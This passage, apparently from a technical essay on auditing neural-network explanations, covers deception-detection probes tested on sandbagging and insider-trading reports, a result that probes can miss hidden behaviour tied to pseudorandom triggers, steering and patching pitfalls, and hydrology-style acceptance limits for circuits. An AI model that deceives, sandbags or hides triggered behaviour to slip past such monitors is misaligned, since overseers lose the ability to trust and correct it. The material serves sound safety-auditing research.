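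*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) kept the training data fixed and changed which part of the activation the probe could use. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A probe on the whole activation scored 0.706 on insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Limiting it to about 15 of the 100 main directions of variation raised the scores to 0.929 and 0.832. Choosing those directions required labelled examples from the test domains, so these scores are upper bounds. When a language model chose the directions from examples in the training data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. A probe limited to the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than one on the whole activation.

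A more flexible probe does not remove the problem. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose hidden behaviour depends on a trigger that approximates a pseudorandom function, which no efficient procedure can distinguish from a random one. The paper proves that a nonlinear probe can fit the training examples perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new ones. This worst-case result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, and nonlinear probes may well succeed with simpler triggers.

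### Reading a property and using a direction

Even a probe that passes every test on shifted data doesn't show that the network uses the property the probe decodes. For example, if a network stores truth in two coordinates and its later layers read only the first, a probe on the second is perfectly accurate but decodes a copy that the network never uses.

To test for use, the auditor can intervene on the direction. Let $\hat w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Ablation removes the activation's component along it, and steering adds a multiple of it:

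$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha \hat w.$$

If ablating a direction leaves the output unchanged, that direction is not necessary for the output, though the network may still have used it if the same information was also stored elsewhere. Steering that changes the output shows that the direction can affect it, but not that the network normally uses it, since a large $\alpha$ can produce activations that no input would.

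In the secret-bit game, the probe that read the truth more accurately had less effect on the model's answers when used for steering. Jayabahu steered a model that had been told to deceive, and measured how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. The rate ranged from 37% to 52% when steering along the direction fitted on both ally and rival trials, and from 16% to 93% along the direction fitted on ally trials alone. However, every trial was steered in the same way, so the second direction may simply favour the answer 1.

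Ying and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along their general truth direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test used factual questions, which favour directions learned from facts.

Steering does not single out one direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the first-order effect of a steering vector $v$ on the model's output scores. This effect is $\alpha J v$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and the matrix $J$ measures how sensitive the outputs are to the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same first-order effect. Because $J$ changes with the prompt, $J v_0$ would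 have to be zero on every prompt of interest for this to hold throughout.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random perpendicular vector to $v$ in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, it made little difference to how formal, polite or truthful a classifier judged the text to be. The evidence for exact ties is weaker. The added vectors had length 1, which may be short compared with $v$. Adding a vector as long as $v$ shifted the next-token scores 54% to 84% as much as steering itself had in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. A vector with $J v_0 = 0$ would have shifted them very little. Auditors comparing steering vectors should therefore look at the whole output distribution, because vectors that a classifier scores alike can affect that distribution very differently.

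### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers can also limit activation patching to a single direction, replacing only the activation's component along it. That component and the rest of the activation each come from a real input, but the combination may never occur on one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the danger with a network that copies its input. The network turns $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The first value has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

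Suppose the input is 1 and the other input is 5. Swapping the third value gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and also outputs 5. This swap takes part of the inputs' difference in the first value, which the output ignores, and adds it to the second value, which is otherwise inactive. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion because the intervention succeeds by activating a dormant pathway.

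They reported the same effect for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In one MLP, they trained a direction so that swapping activations along it would reverse the model's preference between the two names. This swap reduced the preference by 46.7%, whereas swapping the MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

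In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this last test would also reject the third hidden value in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues considered the right answer. Part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ lies where the output weights cancel out, and without that part the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues added that the trained directions in GPT-2's MLPs flipped the preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they took as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so shifting half of the preference is a lot for one component.

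Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, have since proposed comparing a direction's effect with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, a reference point that requires no training. They proved that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the state add up, to first order, to the effect of swapping the whole. In the toy network the sum is exact. Swaps along $(1, 1, 0)$, $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ change the output by +4, −4 and +4, and swapping the whole state changes it by +4. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, so an unusually large effect is not a sign that a direction isolates a concept well.

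Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training objective, which usually keeps rewarding a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a sentiment direction trained with this objective just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. When they changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the whole input, the learned effects came close to that target across fourteen models. Inside the network, directions trained with the usual objective had effects even where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

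This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that a strong learned effect may not reflect what the network normally does, and Wu and colleagues' suspicion of the training method. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues presented as a success, which lies in the running vector between layers, had a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% against 123.6%).

The comparison would not flag $(1, 1, 0)$ in the toy network, though, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The auditor would catch it by swapping only the first two values, which together change nothing.

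### Fitting rivals and finding where they split

To find rival probes, the auditor should vary the fitting method, the layer, the prompts and the strength of the penalty. For example, logistic regression and the difference between the two classes' average activations often give different directions. Random splits of the data show how much sampling matters, but every split of the truth-and-style data contains the same coincidence, so she also needs training sets from different sources.

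She then freezes every probe that passes on held-out examples and runs them all on data where the label and its likely stand-ins differ. For the bank's network, this data would cover applicants with a suspect postcode or a poor repayment record, but not both.

Finding inputs on which probes disagree requires no labels, so a researcher can search a large pool of new inputs. She should record how often each pair of probes disagrees, what those inputs have in common, and how each probe was fitted. If she also refits probes on the new data, she should report their scores beside those of the frozen probes. The inputs that produce disagreements are useful for testing which probe to choose.

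Directions are worth comparing only after predictions. The truth and style probes have a cosine similarity of 0, yet they agree on every training example. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those activations. For the truth and style probes, it is 1 on the training data, 0 if all four combinations are equally common, and −1 if only the mismatched ones occur.

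The plain cosine predicts transfer only moderately well. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found a correlation of 0.59 between the similarity of two probes and their performance on each other's tasks. In Ying and colleagues' data, the plain cosine explained 56% of the variance in transfer, and the weighted cosine explained 98%. Much of that near-perfect fit is expected, because the second probe in each pair was trained on the test domain's labels and nearly reproduced them.

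### When averaging helps and when it hides a confound

If the errors of $m$ probes have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two are correlated by $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}\right).$$

Averaging ten probes cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single probe's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 82% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. Averaging therefore helps when probes differ because of sampling noise, but does little about a confound they share.

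An average can also misrepresent the probes behind it. On the true statement in informal style, nine style probes and one truth probe average −0.8, which is a confident wrong answer. Five of each average 0, which looks like a borderline case even though no probe scored the statement near 0. The auditor should report the spread of the scores along with the average.

Probes for different kinds of deception are also hard to combine. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe raised the mean AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721, while the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. They chose the specialised probes using the test results, so 0.797 is optimistic. They suggest combining such probes, but averaging the scores would dilute an alarm from the only probe that fits the case. Taking the highest score would preserve that alarm but produce more false alarms.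 Ten independent probes that each flag 1% of honest answers would together flag 9.6% of them.

Unlike averaging the probes, pooling their training data can add examples in which the label and its stand-in differ. Joint training worked for this reason in Ying and colleagues' datasets, and probably in Jayabahu's game. But it requires labelled examples of the relevant kind of deception, and an auditor whose model has never been caught lying may not have any.

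## Setting the limits an explanation must meet

An auditor who has searched for rival explanations may have dozens of circuits, latents or probes, and needs a rule for deciding which to keep. Some hydrologists gave up the obvious rule, which is to keep only the model with the best score, when they saw how many other models scored almost as well. Hydrologists had followed that rule for decades, and many still do.

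### Why some hydrologists gave up on the best model

A rainfall-runoff model takes a record of rain and predicts the flow of a river. Its parameters include quantities that nobody can measure for a whole catchment (the land that drains into the river), such as how fast water moves through the soil. The modeller therefore adjusts them until the predicted flow matches the measured flow. A common score for the match is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

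$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_t - M_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t - \bar Q)^2},$$

where $Q_t$ is the measured flow at time $t$, $M_t$ is the model's prediction and $\bar Q$ is the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

From the 1970s, some modellers used Monte Carlo methods instead of searching for a single optimum. They ran the model with large numbers of random parameter sets and looked at where the good scores fell. Beven reports that acceptable fits usually occur far from the best one. The best one also moves when the modeller changes the calibration period or the score.

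In 1981, Hornberger and Spear proposed sorting parameter sets into behavioural and non-behavioural ones. But the sets' scores ranged from very good to very poor, with no gap at which to draw the line. In a 1985 study, Hornberger and colleagues classified the top 30% as behavioural. A rule like that always accepts some parameter sets, even if all of them produce bad models.

Hydrologists still disagree about this. A group at the University of Arizona published some of the clearest evidence of scattered good fits, yet kept looking for better ways to find the optimum. Beven himself accepts a single optimal model for real-time flood forecasting, where new measurements keep correcting the forecast. *A short history of philosophies of hydrological model evaluation and hypothesis testing* (Beven, 2025) distinguishes nine philosophies of model evaluation.

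### Five million models of the Earth

Geophysicists had already tried a stricter rule, which required a model to match every observation within a set range. In 1968 Frank Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior, each giving the density and the speeds of two kinds of seismic wave at 23 depths. He tested them against 97 periods at which the whole Earth vibrates, the travel times of seismic waves, and the planet's mass and moment of inertia. Six models passed, but the standard Earth model of the time did not. Press then discarded three of the six because their density barely changed with depth in the deep mantle.

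Press considered another constraint that would have left a single model, but noted that it was "not founded in either theory or experiment". An auditor who prefers the smallest circuit is similarly tempted to impose an unfounded constraint because it leaves a single explanation.

*Monte Carlo Methods in Geophysical Inverse Problems* (Sambridge and Mosegaard, 2002) describes two early criticisms of this approach. The first was that nobody can know whether the search has tried enough models, because the acceptable ones may lie in separate regions of parameter space and a random search can miss a whole region. The second was that random generation almost never produces a simple model, so the models that pass tend to be needlessly complicated. The first criticism also applies to any circuit search too large to be exhaustive. The circuits that pass are a sample of the acceptable set, and the auditor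 should describe them as a sample.

### Bounds that every prediction must meet

Beven's manifesto makes this kind of test into a general method. Before running any model, the modeller sets a lower and an upper bound around each observation. These are the limits of acceptability. A model with parameters $\theta$ is acceptable only if

$$Q_{\min}(x,t) < M(\theta, x, t) < Q_{\max}(x,t)$$

for every observation, at every place $x$ and time $t$. Models that come closer to the observations may get more weight later, but a single prediction outside the bounds is enough for rejection.

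The width of the bounds depends on what the modeller knows about the observations. Instruments have errors, and so does the rainfall record that drives the model. The model may also predict a different quantity from the one the instrument measures, even if both have the same name. For example, a model may give the average soil moisture over a grid square several metres wide, while the measurement comes from a small sample at one point. Beven combines such differences into an "effective observation error", which need not be symmetric around the measured value.

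Statisticians usually treat a miss differently, writing the measured flow as $Q = M + \varepsilon$ and fitting a second model to the error $\varepsilon$, which may include a constant bias. If the river model always predicts too little, the bias term can make up the shortfall. The river model's likelihood may then be low, but it is never zero. Beven allows no such compensation, even for the best model available, so every model can fail.

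In some studies, no version of the model has met all the limits. Beven cites a 1996 study in which every parameter set of a hydrological model failed 10 of 13 limits. He also cites *Uncertainty propagation and speculation in projective forecasts of environmental change*, in which Van Straten and Keesman (1991) modelled algae in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. None of the runs of their simplest model met the original limits, so they widened the limits by 50% "to accommodate the apparent structural error". They were open about this, but the reasoning is circular, because they relaxed limits meant to detect a faulty structure in order to allow for one.

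Beven's *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* (2018) describes a more extreme case. Researchers ran a widely used water-quality model five million times for a small catchment in Cumbria, England. To retain even the best 1,001 runs, they had to widen the limits by a factor of 5.3. Beven suggests that hydrologists would probably accept a factor of two but perhaps not ten, and leaves the exact cutoff open.

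### A river for which every model failed

The flood study by Beven, Page and colleagues (2024), in *UPH Problem 20*, shows what modellers can do after a total rejection. It applied a model called Dynamic Topmodel to the River Kent, also in Cumbria. The aim was to find parameter sets that could predict how natural flood defences, such as small hillside reservoirs, would change the height of floods.

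The researchers derived the limits from runoff coefficients. A storm's runoff coefficient is the volume of water it sends down the river divided by the volume of rain. It should never exceed 1, but it does for some recorded storms on the Kent, partly because there are no rain gauges on the higher ground. For each storm, they found similar past storms and used the middle 95% of their coefficients to scale the measured flow up and down. Suppose a storm had a coefficient of 0.8 and the middle 95% for similar storms ranged from 0.6 to 1.1. A measured flow of 100 cubic metres per second would then have limits of about 75 and 138.

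In *On (in)validating environmental models. 2. Implementation of a Turing-like Test*, Beven, Lane and colleagues (2022) applied such limits to 100,000 random parameter sets, allowing two hours for errors in timing. None stayed inside the limits throughout, although some had efficiencies above 0.9, which many hydrologists would consider good.

The researchers then tried allowing some misses:

| Share of time steps that must fall inside the limits | Parameter sets that pass |
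|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0 |
| 95% | 1 |
| 90% | 498 |

But some of the 498 greatly overpredicted the highest floods. Those peaks take up only a few time steps, so a model can miss all of them and still pass at 90%.

Since the purpose was to predict flood peaks, the researchers then applied the limits to the peaks alone. They found 3,249 parameter sets that passed at all of the 26 highest peaks, but none that passed at all 40 they checked. When tested on earlier floods, 118 of the 3,249 stayed within the limits at all ten of the highest peaks in 2005, and 1,343 did so for the ten highest in 2009. The 2024 paper went back to using all time steps but ranked them by flow. For every flow threshold down to 10 cubic metres per second, it allowed at most 5% of the time steps above that threshold to fall outside the limits. 2,064 parameter sets passed, and none of those with the highest efficiencies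 was among them.

The focus on peaks is defensible because the purpose was clear from the start. The choice of 26 peaks is less defensible, because the number of surviving explanations drops by about three quarters at the 27th, which suggests that the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing the results.

For the flood defences themselves, Beven, Page and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding on fitness‐for‐purpose*, applied a stricter test. The test covered peaks from all three periods and required a minimum area of saturated ground in the largest storm. Only 67 of the 100,000 parameter sets passed. They used all 67 to simulate 1,549 small banks that hold water back on the hillsides, and found that the banks would reduce flood peaks and damage only slightly.

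### From a catchment to a network

An auditor can borrow this method by treating the network as the catchment and the explanations as the models:

| Hydrology | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Catchment | Trained network |
| Rainfall | Prompts |
| Measured flow | The network's outputs, with and without interventions |
| A model with its parameter values | An explanation, such as a circuit |
| Errors in the rain and flow records | Almost none in the outputs, but some from the ablation |

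The analogy is weakest in the last row. A hydrologist never knows exactly how much rain fell, whereas an auditor with access to the network knows the prompt exactly and can record every activation. Running the same prompt again gives the same output, apart from rounding. The main reason for wide limits in hydrology therefore doesn't apply to the network.

Some margin is still reasonable, for two other reasons. First, a circuit is a deliberate simplification, so the auditor has to decide how much of the behaviour it may leave unexplained. That amount depends on the purpose of the audit, not on measurement error. Second, the test introduces errors of its own. Ablation can put the network into states that no prompt would produce, which may make a correct circuit fail. Zero ablation, for example, reduced three of Makou and colleagues' Pythia models to near-chance accuracy.

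The auditor can estimate this second kind of error by repeating the test with different replacement activations. If a circuit's score moves by three points between repeats, a two-point difference between circuits means little. *On (in)validating environmental models. 1. Principles for formulating a Turing-like Test* (Beven and Lane, 2022) makes the equivalent point about river models, which nobody should expect to perform better than the data used to run and test them.

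Metrics with the same name can also measure different things, as edge-level and source-level accuracy do. A limit of "90% faithfulness" is therefore meaningless until the auditor says which test it refers to.

A circuit also differs from a river model in that it is part of the system it explains. A circuit that includes the whole network reproduces the network perfectly but explains nothing, so limits for circuits need to keep a circuit from passing just because it is large.

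The auditor can also make new observations whenever she likes, which is a large advantage over hydrologists, who have to wait for the next flood.

### Draft limits for a circuit

The numbers below are illustrations. An auditor would have to justify her own for each network and purpose.

| Limit | Test | Illustrative bound |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone, tested at edge level, gives the same answer as the network | At least 90% in every input group |
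| Necessity | The network does the task with the circuit removed | No more than 10 points above chance in any group |
| Transfer | The same circuit runs on prompts written after the search | At least 85% in every group |
| Margin over chance | 99 random circuits of equal size take the faithfulness test | At least 20 points above the best of them |

Faithfulness needs a limit for each group because an average can hide a failure. Suppose the auditor of the bank's loan network tests 1,000 applicants. For 900 of them, the postcode and the repayment history favor the same decision, and a circuit that reads only repayment history agrees with the network 99% of the time. For the other 100, the two conflict, and the agreement is 60%. The overall agreement is 95.1%, but the circuit fails on the applicants who matter most to the audit. The auditor may also allow no misses on some especially important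 individual cases.

It also helps to record how badly a circuit fails. If $A_g$ is its agreement with the network in group $g$ and $a_g$ is the limit, the stretch factor is

$$s = \max_g \frac{1 - A_g}{1 - a_g}.$$

A circuit passes if $s$ is at most 1. The repayment circuit has a stretch factor of 4 because it disagrees with the network on 40% of the second group, and the limit is 10%. The 5.3 in the water-quality study is the same kind of number.

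Each group needs enough prompts to show whether a circuit meets the limit. If a circuit's true agreement with the network is exactly at the 90% limit, it has a 2% chance of matching the network on 96 or more of 100 prompts, and a 4% chance of matching it on 84 or fewer. A score of 96 or more is therefore good evidence that the circuit meets the limit, and a score of 84 or less is good evidence that it does not. If the score is between 85 and 95, the auditor should test more prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the inconclusive range shrinks to roughly 88% to 92%.

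If she has to stop before settling the question, she should keep the postcode circuit. Beven argues that wrongly rejecting a model is usually worse than wrongly accepting one, because a bad model will probably fail a later test, but modellers seldom return to a model they have rejected. In an audit, wrongly discarding the circuit would make all the explanations in the report appear to agree.

Whether to set a necessity limit depends on what the auditor claims. In the toy network with two copies of the input, removing $A$ changes nothing because the network can still use $B$. A necessity limit therefore rejects $A$ alone and $B$ alone, and keeps only the circuit with both. The limit is appropriate if the auditor claims to have found the whole mechanism. If she claims only that $A$ is one working pathway, she should drop the limit and call the explanation partial. In the bank's network, a necessity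 test would have shown the first auditor that the repayment pathway was not the whole mechanism, because after she removed it, the network would still have refused most of the same applicants through the postcode pathway.

Testing whether a circuit transfers is like testing the river models on the floods of 2005 and 2009. The auditor must not refit the circuit for the new prompts. These prompts should differ from the original ones in ways that ought not to matter, such as names, wording and length.

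The comparison with random circuits keeps a circuit from passing just because it is large. The whole network easily passes the other three limits, but the only random circuit of equal size is the network itself, so its margin over random circuits is zero. Random circuits that match only the total number of edges may be easy to beat. A harder comparison also matches the number of edges in each layer.

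A single number can't serve as the limit for every metric. Mahale's threshold rule, for example, was far stricter on sufficiency than on comprehensiveness.

The auditor would keep the same structure for a feature dictionary or a probe but use different tests. A latent might have to recur across training runs and have similar effects when removed, and a probe might have to predict the label accurately on data where the label and its likely stand-ins differ.

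### Who sets the limits

Beven and Lane recommend that everyone with a stake in the result agree on the criteria before testing begins, with expert advice where necessary. They are wary of leaving the criteria to modellers. In one comparison of 21 land-surface models on a catchment in northern Scandinavia, the results varied widely, but the study's 26 authors rejected only one model, because its water balance was off by more than 3 millimetres a year. Beven and Lane suspect that loyalty to a research community partly explains this.

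People without formal credentials can also improve the tests. In Pickering, a flood-prone town in Yorkshire, scientists worked with flood victims on a new model. Beven and colleagues report that residents questioned assumptions made by both the modellers and the government agency, including whether storing water on the floodplain was feasible, and that this led the town to adopt a different flood strategy. Rejected applicants might be the first to suggest testing the bank's network on people with good records and bad postcodes.

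The developer should not set the limits alone. Loose limits would let a flattering explanation pass, but very strict limits can suit the developer just as well, because they may exclude the circuit that reads postcodes. As a safeguard, a regulator or an independent panel could set the limits and file a dated copy before the auditor starts the search.

Beven and Lane also mention a method that gives more weight to experts who have done well on preliminary questions. A panel for network audits could practise setting limits on small networks with known mechanisms. The limits are too strict if they reject the true circuit and too loose if they accept one known to be wrong.

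### How purpose changes them

The limits depend on what the model is for. For flood forecasting, Beven and Lane would accept a model that predicts water levels well even if it doesn't conserve water. A model meant to explain how a catchment works would have to conserve water and also get the flow paths right.

An auditor who only wants to predict the network's decisions can rely on faithfulness and transfer, and leave out necessity. If she wants to switch a behaviour off, she most needs to test necessity and check that the rest of the network still works. To claim that the bank's network does not use postcodes, she needs to include the groups in which postcode and repayment record conflict. She also needs to test the postcode pathway directly, because the network may still use postcodes even if a faithful circuit leaves them out.

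### The charge of arbitrariness

Critics have long objected that thresholds of this kind are subjective, with no clear reason to choose 90% over 85%. Beven replies that every alternative also involves judgement. A modeller who picks the best fit has to choose a score and a calibration period, and one who uses a formal likelihood has to assume a structure for the errors. Fedra, van Straten and Beck (1981), in *Uncertainty and Arbitrariness in Ecosystems Modelling*, had already pointed out that calibrating a large model depends on arbitrary choices. Setting limits at least lets readers see the judgement and dispute it.

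This is a good answer to the suggestion that some other method avoids subjectivity, but a weaker one to the worry that two honest auditors could choose different limits and reach different conclusions, since writing down a limit does not make it the right one. The auditor can reduce the problem by repeating the analysis with tighter and looser limits. If the postcode circuit passes at 85% and 90% but fails at 92%, the auditor should tell the reader that a difference of two percentage points in the limit determines whether the circuit is excluded.

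An auditor who repeats the analysis with alternative limits should choose those limits in advance too, and report all the outcomes. This is different from changing the limits after an unwelcome result.

### When no explanation passes

An auditor who finds no acceptable circuit will be tempted to relax the limits until one passes. Beven reports that papers rejecting every version of a model are hard to publish, especially if a referee helped to develop the model. A paying client may also be unhappy with an audit that rejects every circuit.

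An empty acceptable set is still informative. The behaviour may be spread too widely for any small circuit to capture, or the prompts may mix two mechanisms, as the two name orders in indirect object identification may do. The ablation may be too disruptive, or the search may have missed the circuits that would pass. The auditor can investigate these possibilities by allowing larger circuits, splitting the prompts, changing the replacement activations, or searching again with another program.

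She should report the original failure even if a later attempt succeeds. The entry should give the number and kinds of candidates she tried, the limits they failed, and the stretch factor of the closest one. For the bank's network, it might read: "We tested 400 circuits of up to 2,000 edges, and none met the limits. The closest would need limits 1.8 times as wide, and it failed on applicants with good repayment records and suspect postcodes." A regulator could then ask for more tests on those applicants, even without an accepted explanation of the network.

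## Choosing among the explanations that survive

Suppose three circuits for the bank's loan network meet every limit. All three read repayment history. One also reads how long the applicant has lived at the current address, which the law allows. The other two read the postcode instead, one through attention head 5 and the other through head 9. In the test data, short stays and suspect postcodes nearly always go together, so the three circuits reproduce the network's decisions equally well. The auditor needs a test for which the circuits predict different results.

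### Merging, listing and testing

A researcher should first merge explanations that differ only in notation, so that she doesn't count forty copies of one claim as forty findings. She then writes down what each remaining explanation predicts for each test she could run, runs the test on which the predictions differ most, and rejects every explanation that predicted the wrong result. She chooses the next test in the same way, using the explanations that are left.

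The list for the three circuits might look like this. Each figure is the predicted drop, in percentage points, in the share of applicants the network refuses.

| Intervention | Residence circuit | Postcode circuit, head 5 | Postcode circuit, head 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a late component that all three contain | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Replace the postcode's activation with an average | 0 | 30 | 30 |
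| Remove head 5 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Removing the shared component cannot help her choose, because a 50-point fall in refusals would fit all three circuits and a 20-point fall would rule out all three. Replacing the postcode's activation will rule out at least one circuit whatever the result. A fall near 30 rules out the residence circuit, and a fall near 0 rules out both postcode circuits. A fall of 15 would rule out all three and might mean that the network uses both properties. The third test has an equally large gap between predictions, but the postcode test should come first because it bears on the legal question.

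These predictions assume that each circuit is proposed as the whole mechanism. If the residence circuit is proposed only as one working pathway, it implies nothing about the postcode's activation, and a fall of 30 points does not contradict it. The auditor should therefore specify what each explanation implies about the rest of the network before running any tests.

### Which test to run first

Eslami (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*, turns this procedure into a formula. The paper is about causal models in general, but the rule carries over to circuits. If $V$ is the set of surviving models, the value of a test $q$ is

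$$A(q) = \max_{M, M' \in V} d_q(M, M') - \lambda\, c(q),$$

where $d_q(M, M')$ is the difference between the results that two models predict, $c(q)$ is the cost of the test and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. With $\lambda$ at 2 points per day of work, a test that takes ten days is worth running only if it could reveal a gap of more than 20 points. Smaller differences then go untested, so the auditor should record which pairs she left unresolved to save money.

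The ideal test would be the one where a false explanation's predictions differ most from the network's behavior, but nobody can know beforehand which test that is. Researchers can instead choose tests on which the candidate explanations disagree, but disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all the candidates share. Adding a few randomly chosen interventions takes little extra effort and helps guard against those mistakes.

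The formula also depends only on the most extreme pair of circuits. Suppose sixteen circuits survive. One test separates a single circuit from the other fifteen by 60 points, and another separates two groups of eight by 30 points. The formula ranks the first test higher, although it may remove only one circuit and the second is sure to remove at least eight. Reducing sixteen circuits to one takes four tests if each splits the survivors evenly, but fifteen if each removes one circuit. Eslami's guarantee of fast elimination requires tests that split the survivors into well-separated groups of similar size, and such tests may not exist. Among tests whose gaps are clearly larger than the measurement error, the auditor should prefer the most even split.

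That error depends on the number of applicants. With 100 applicants, a measured fall of 30 points has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to tell 30 from 0. The number of applicants needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 3 points would take about a hundred times as many.

Eslami proves that even a perfect series of tests can identify the true model only up to interventional equivalence, which means it cannot tell apart models that predict the same result for every permitted test. The proof also assumes that the true model is among the candidates. In an audit it may not be, so testing shows only that the remaining circuit is the best of those the search produced.

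### Searching for inputs and interventions

As with probes, the auditor can search a large pool of applications for those on which two circuits give different decisions. Edited applications are often more informative than real ones. For example, she can change only the postcode on an application and see which circuits then give a different decision.

To choose interventions, she can list the edges that appear in only one of the two circuits and group them by component. She then removes each component from both circuits to get their predictions, and from the full network to see which prediction was right. These tests take little effort once she has access to the network. It takes more effort to work out what a verbal explanation predicts, because she can't run it as she would a circuit.

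Explanations with similar descriptions can also disagree about causal effects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses latents from cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders whose latents read from one layer and write to several. Two such latents can activate on similar text and promote similar output tokens, yet have different causal effects. The paper uses this to test circuit graphs, counting a graph as useful if its connections help predict the effects of interventions that the descriptions leave ambiguous. An auditor with two similarly worded explanations should intervene on both before merging them.

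A search that only maximises disagreement will tend to produce strange inputs, or activations that no input would cause. She may learn little from the network's response to these about how it treats real applicants. It is safer to use activations recorded on other realistic inputs and to check that the disagreement recurs on new applicants of the same kind.

### Why more data of the same sort may not help

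Hydrologists have had mixed results with this strategy. In *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes*, Beven (2012) calls for critical experiments, observations chosen to distinguish rival models. He says hydrologists have not often tried them, and suspects that many think they are infeasible with the available instruments and money.

More measurements of a familiar kind often fail to separate rival explanations. A model that assumes uniform soil gets the depth of the water table wrong at many wells across a hillside. But the modeller can vary the soil's properties from place to place until the predictions match, and so can a modeller with a rival theory, because each new well brings new parameters to adjust. It is just as hard to find out whether water leaks away through deep rock. A model with a leak has at least one extra parameter, and Beven thinks errors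 in the other terms of the water balance would probably hide any improvement.

If an auditor refits every circuit to each new batch of prompts, a wrong circuit can avoid being ruled out in the same way, so she should freeze the circuits first. Adding more applicants from the bank's files wouldn't help much either, because nearly all of them would still have both a short stay and a suspect postcode, or neither.

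A different kind of observation is more promising. For example, a chemical tracer can show how much of a river flood is new rain and how much is older water from the soil, which the flow record alone cannot show. Similarly, an auditor can run a network on an invented applicant who has lived in a suspect postcode for twenty years, or replace the postcode's activation and leave everything else unchanged.

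### Better scores and shorter descriptions

If no feasible test separates the surviving explanations, the auditor may want a tie-breaker, but choosing the one with a slightly higher score can mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size on four language-model tasks, using a faithfulness score based on KL divergence. The circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Some worse circuits even outscored the reference circuit for a known mechanism.

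Another common choice is the sparsest circuit. Simply preferring fewer parts is hard to defend, and Méloux and colleagues ask why a quite different explanation should be rejected for having one more node. In their experiments, selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation.

Description length is a more careful version because it measures both size and error in bits, so one can be weighed against the other. The auditor adds the bits needed to name the circuit's edges to the bits needed to list the prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's. Picking out 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges takes about 974 bits, and one more edge adds about 8. If the circuit is wrong on 30 of 1,000 yes-or-no prompts, each error takes about 5 bits to list. An extra edge therefore shortens the total description if it removes two errors, but not if it removes only one.

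This calculation depends on the vocabulary used to describe the circuit. The description of a circuit of whole attention heads is short if it lists heads but long if it lists edges, so two auditors using different vocabularies can rank the same circuits differently.

The best argument for simplicity is that there are vastly more large circuits than small ones, so a search among large circuits will find more that pass by luck. This is a reason to demand more evidence for a large circuit, but it doesn't show that the network itself avoids redundancy, since ordinary training does not penalise a network for doing the same job twice. In the toy network with two copies of the input, the smallest circuits each omit a pathway that works. An auditor who prefers the smallest circuit for the bank could discard the postcode pathway for the same reason.

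### Agreement across runs and kinds of evidence

Stability across runs has a clearer purpose, which is to let a second auditor reproduce the result. But a method can be stable and still biased, as with feature dictionaries.

Keeping only the edges found in most runs has a similar justification when the runs differ because of sampling noise. It worked reasonably well in the copying study, with a threshold of three conditions out of five. But this method can produce a circuit that no run found. If three runs return the edges {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each edge appears in two runs, so the resulting circuit is {a, b, c}. The auditor has to test this new circuit against the same limits as the others.

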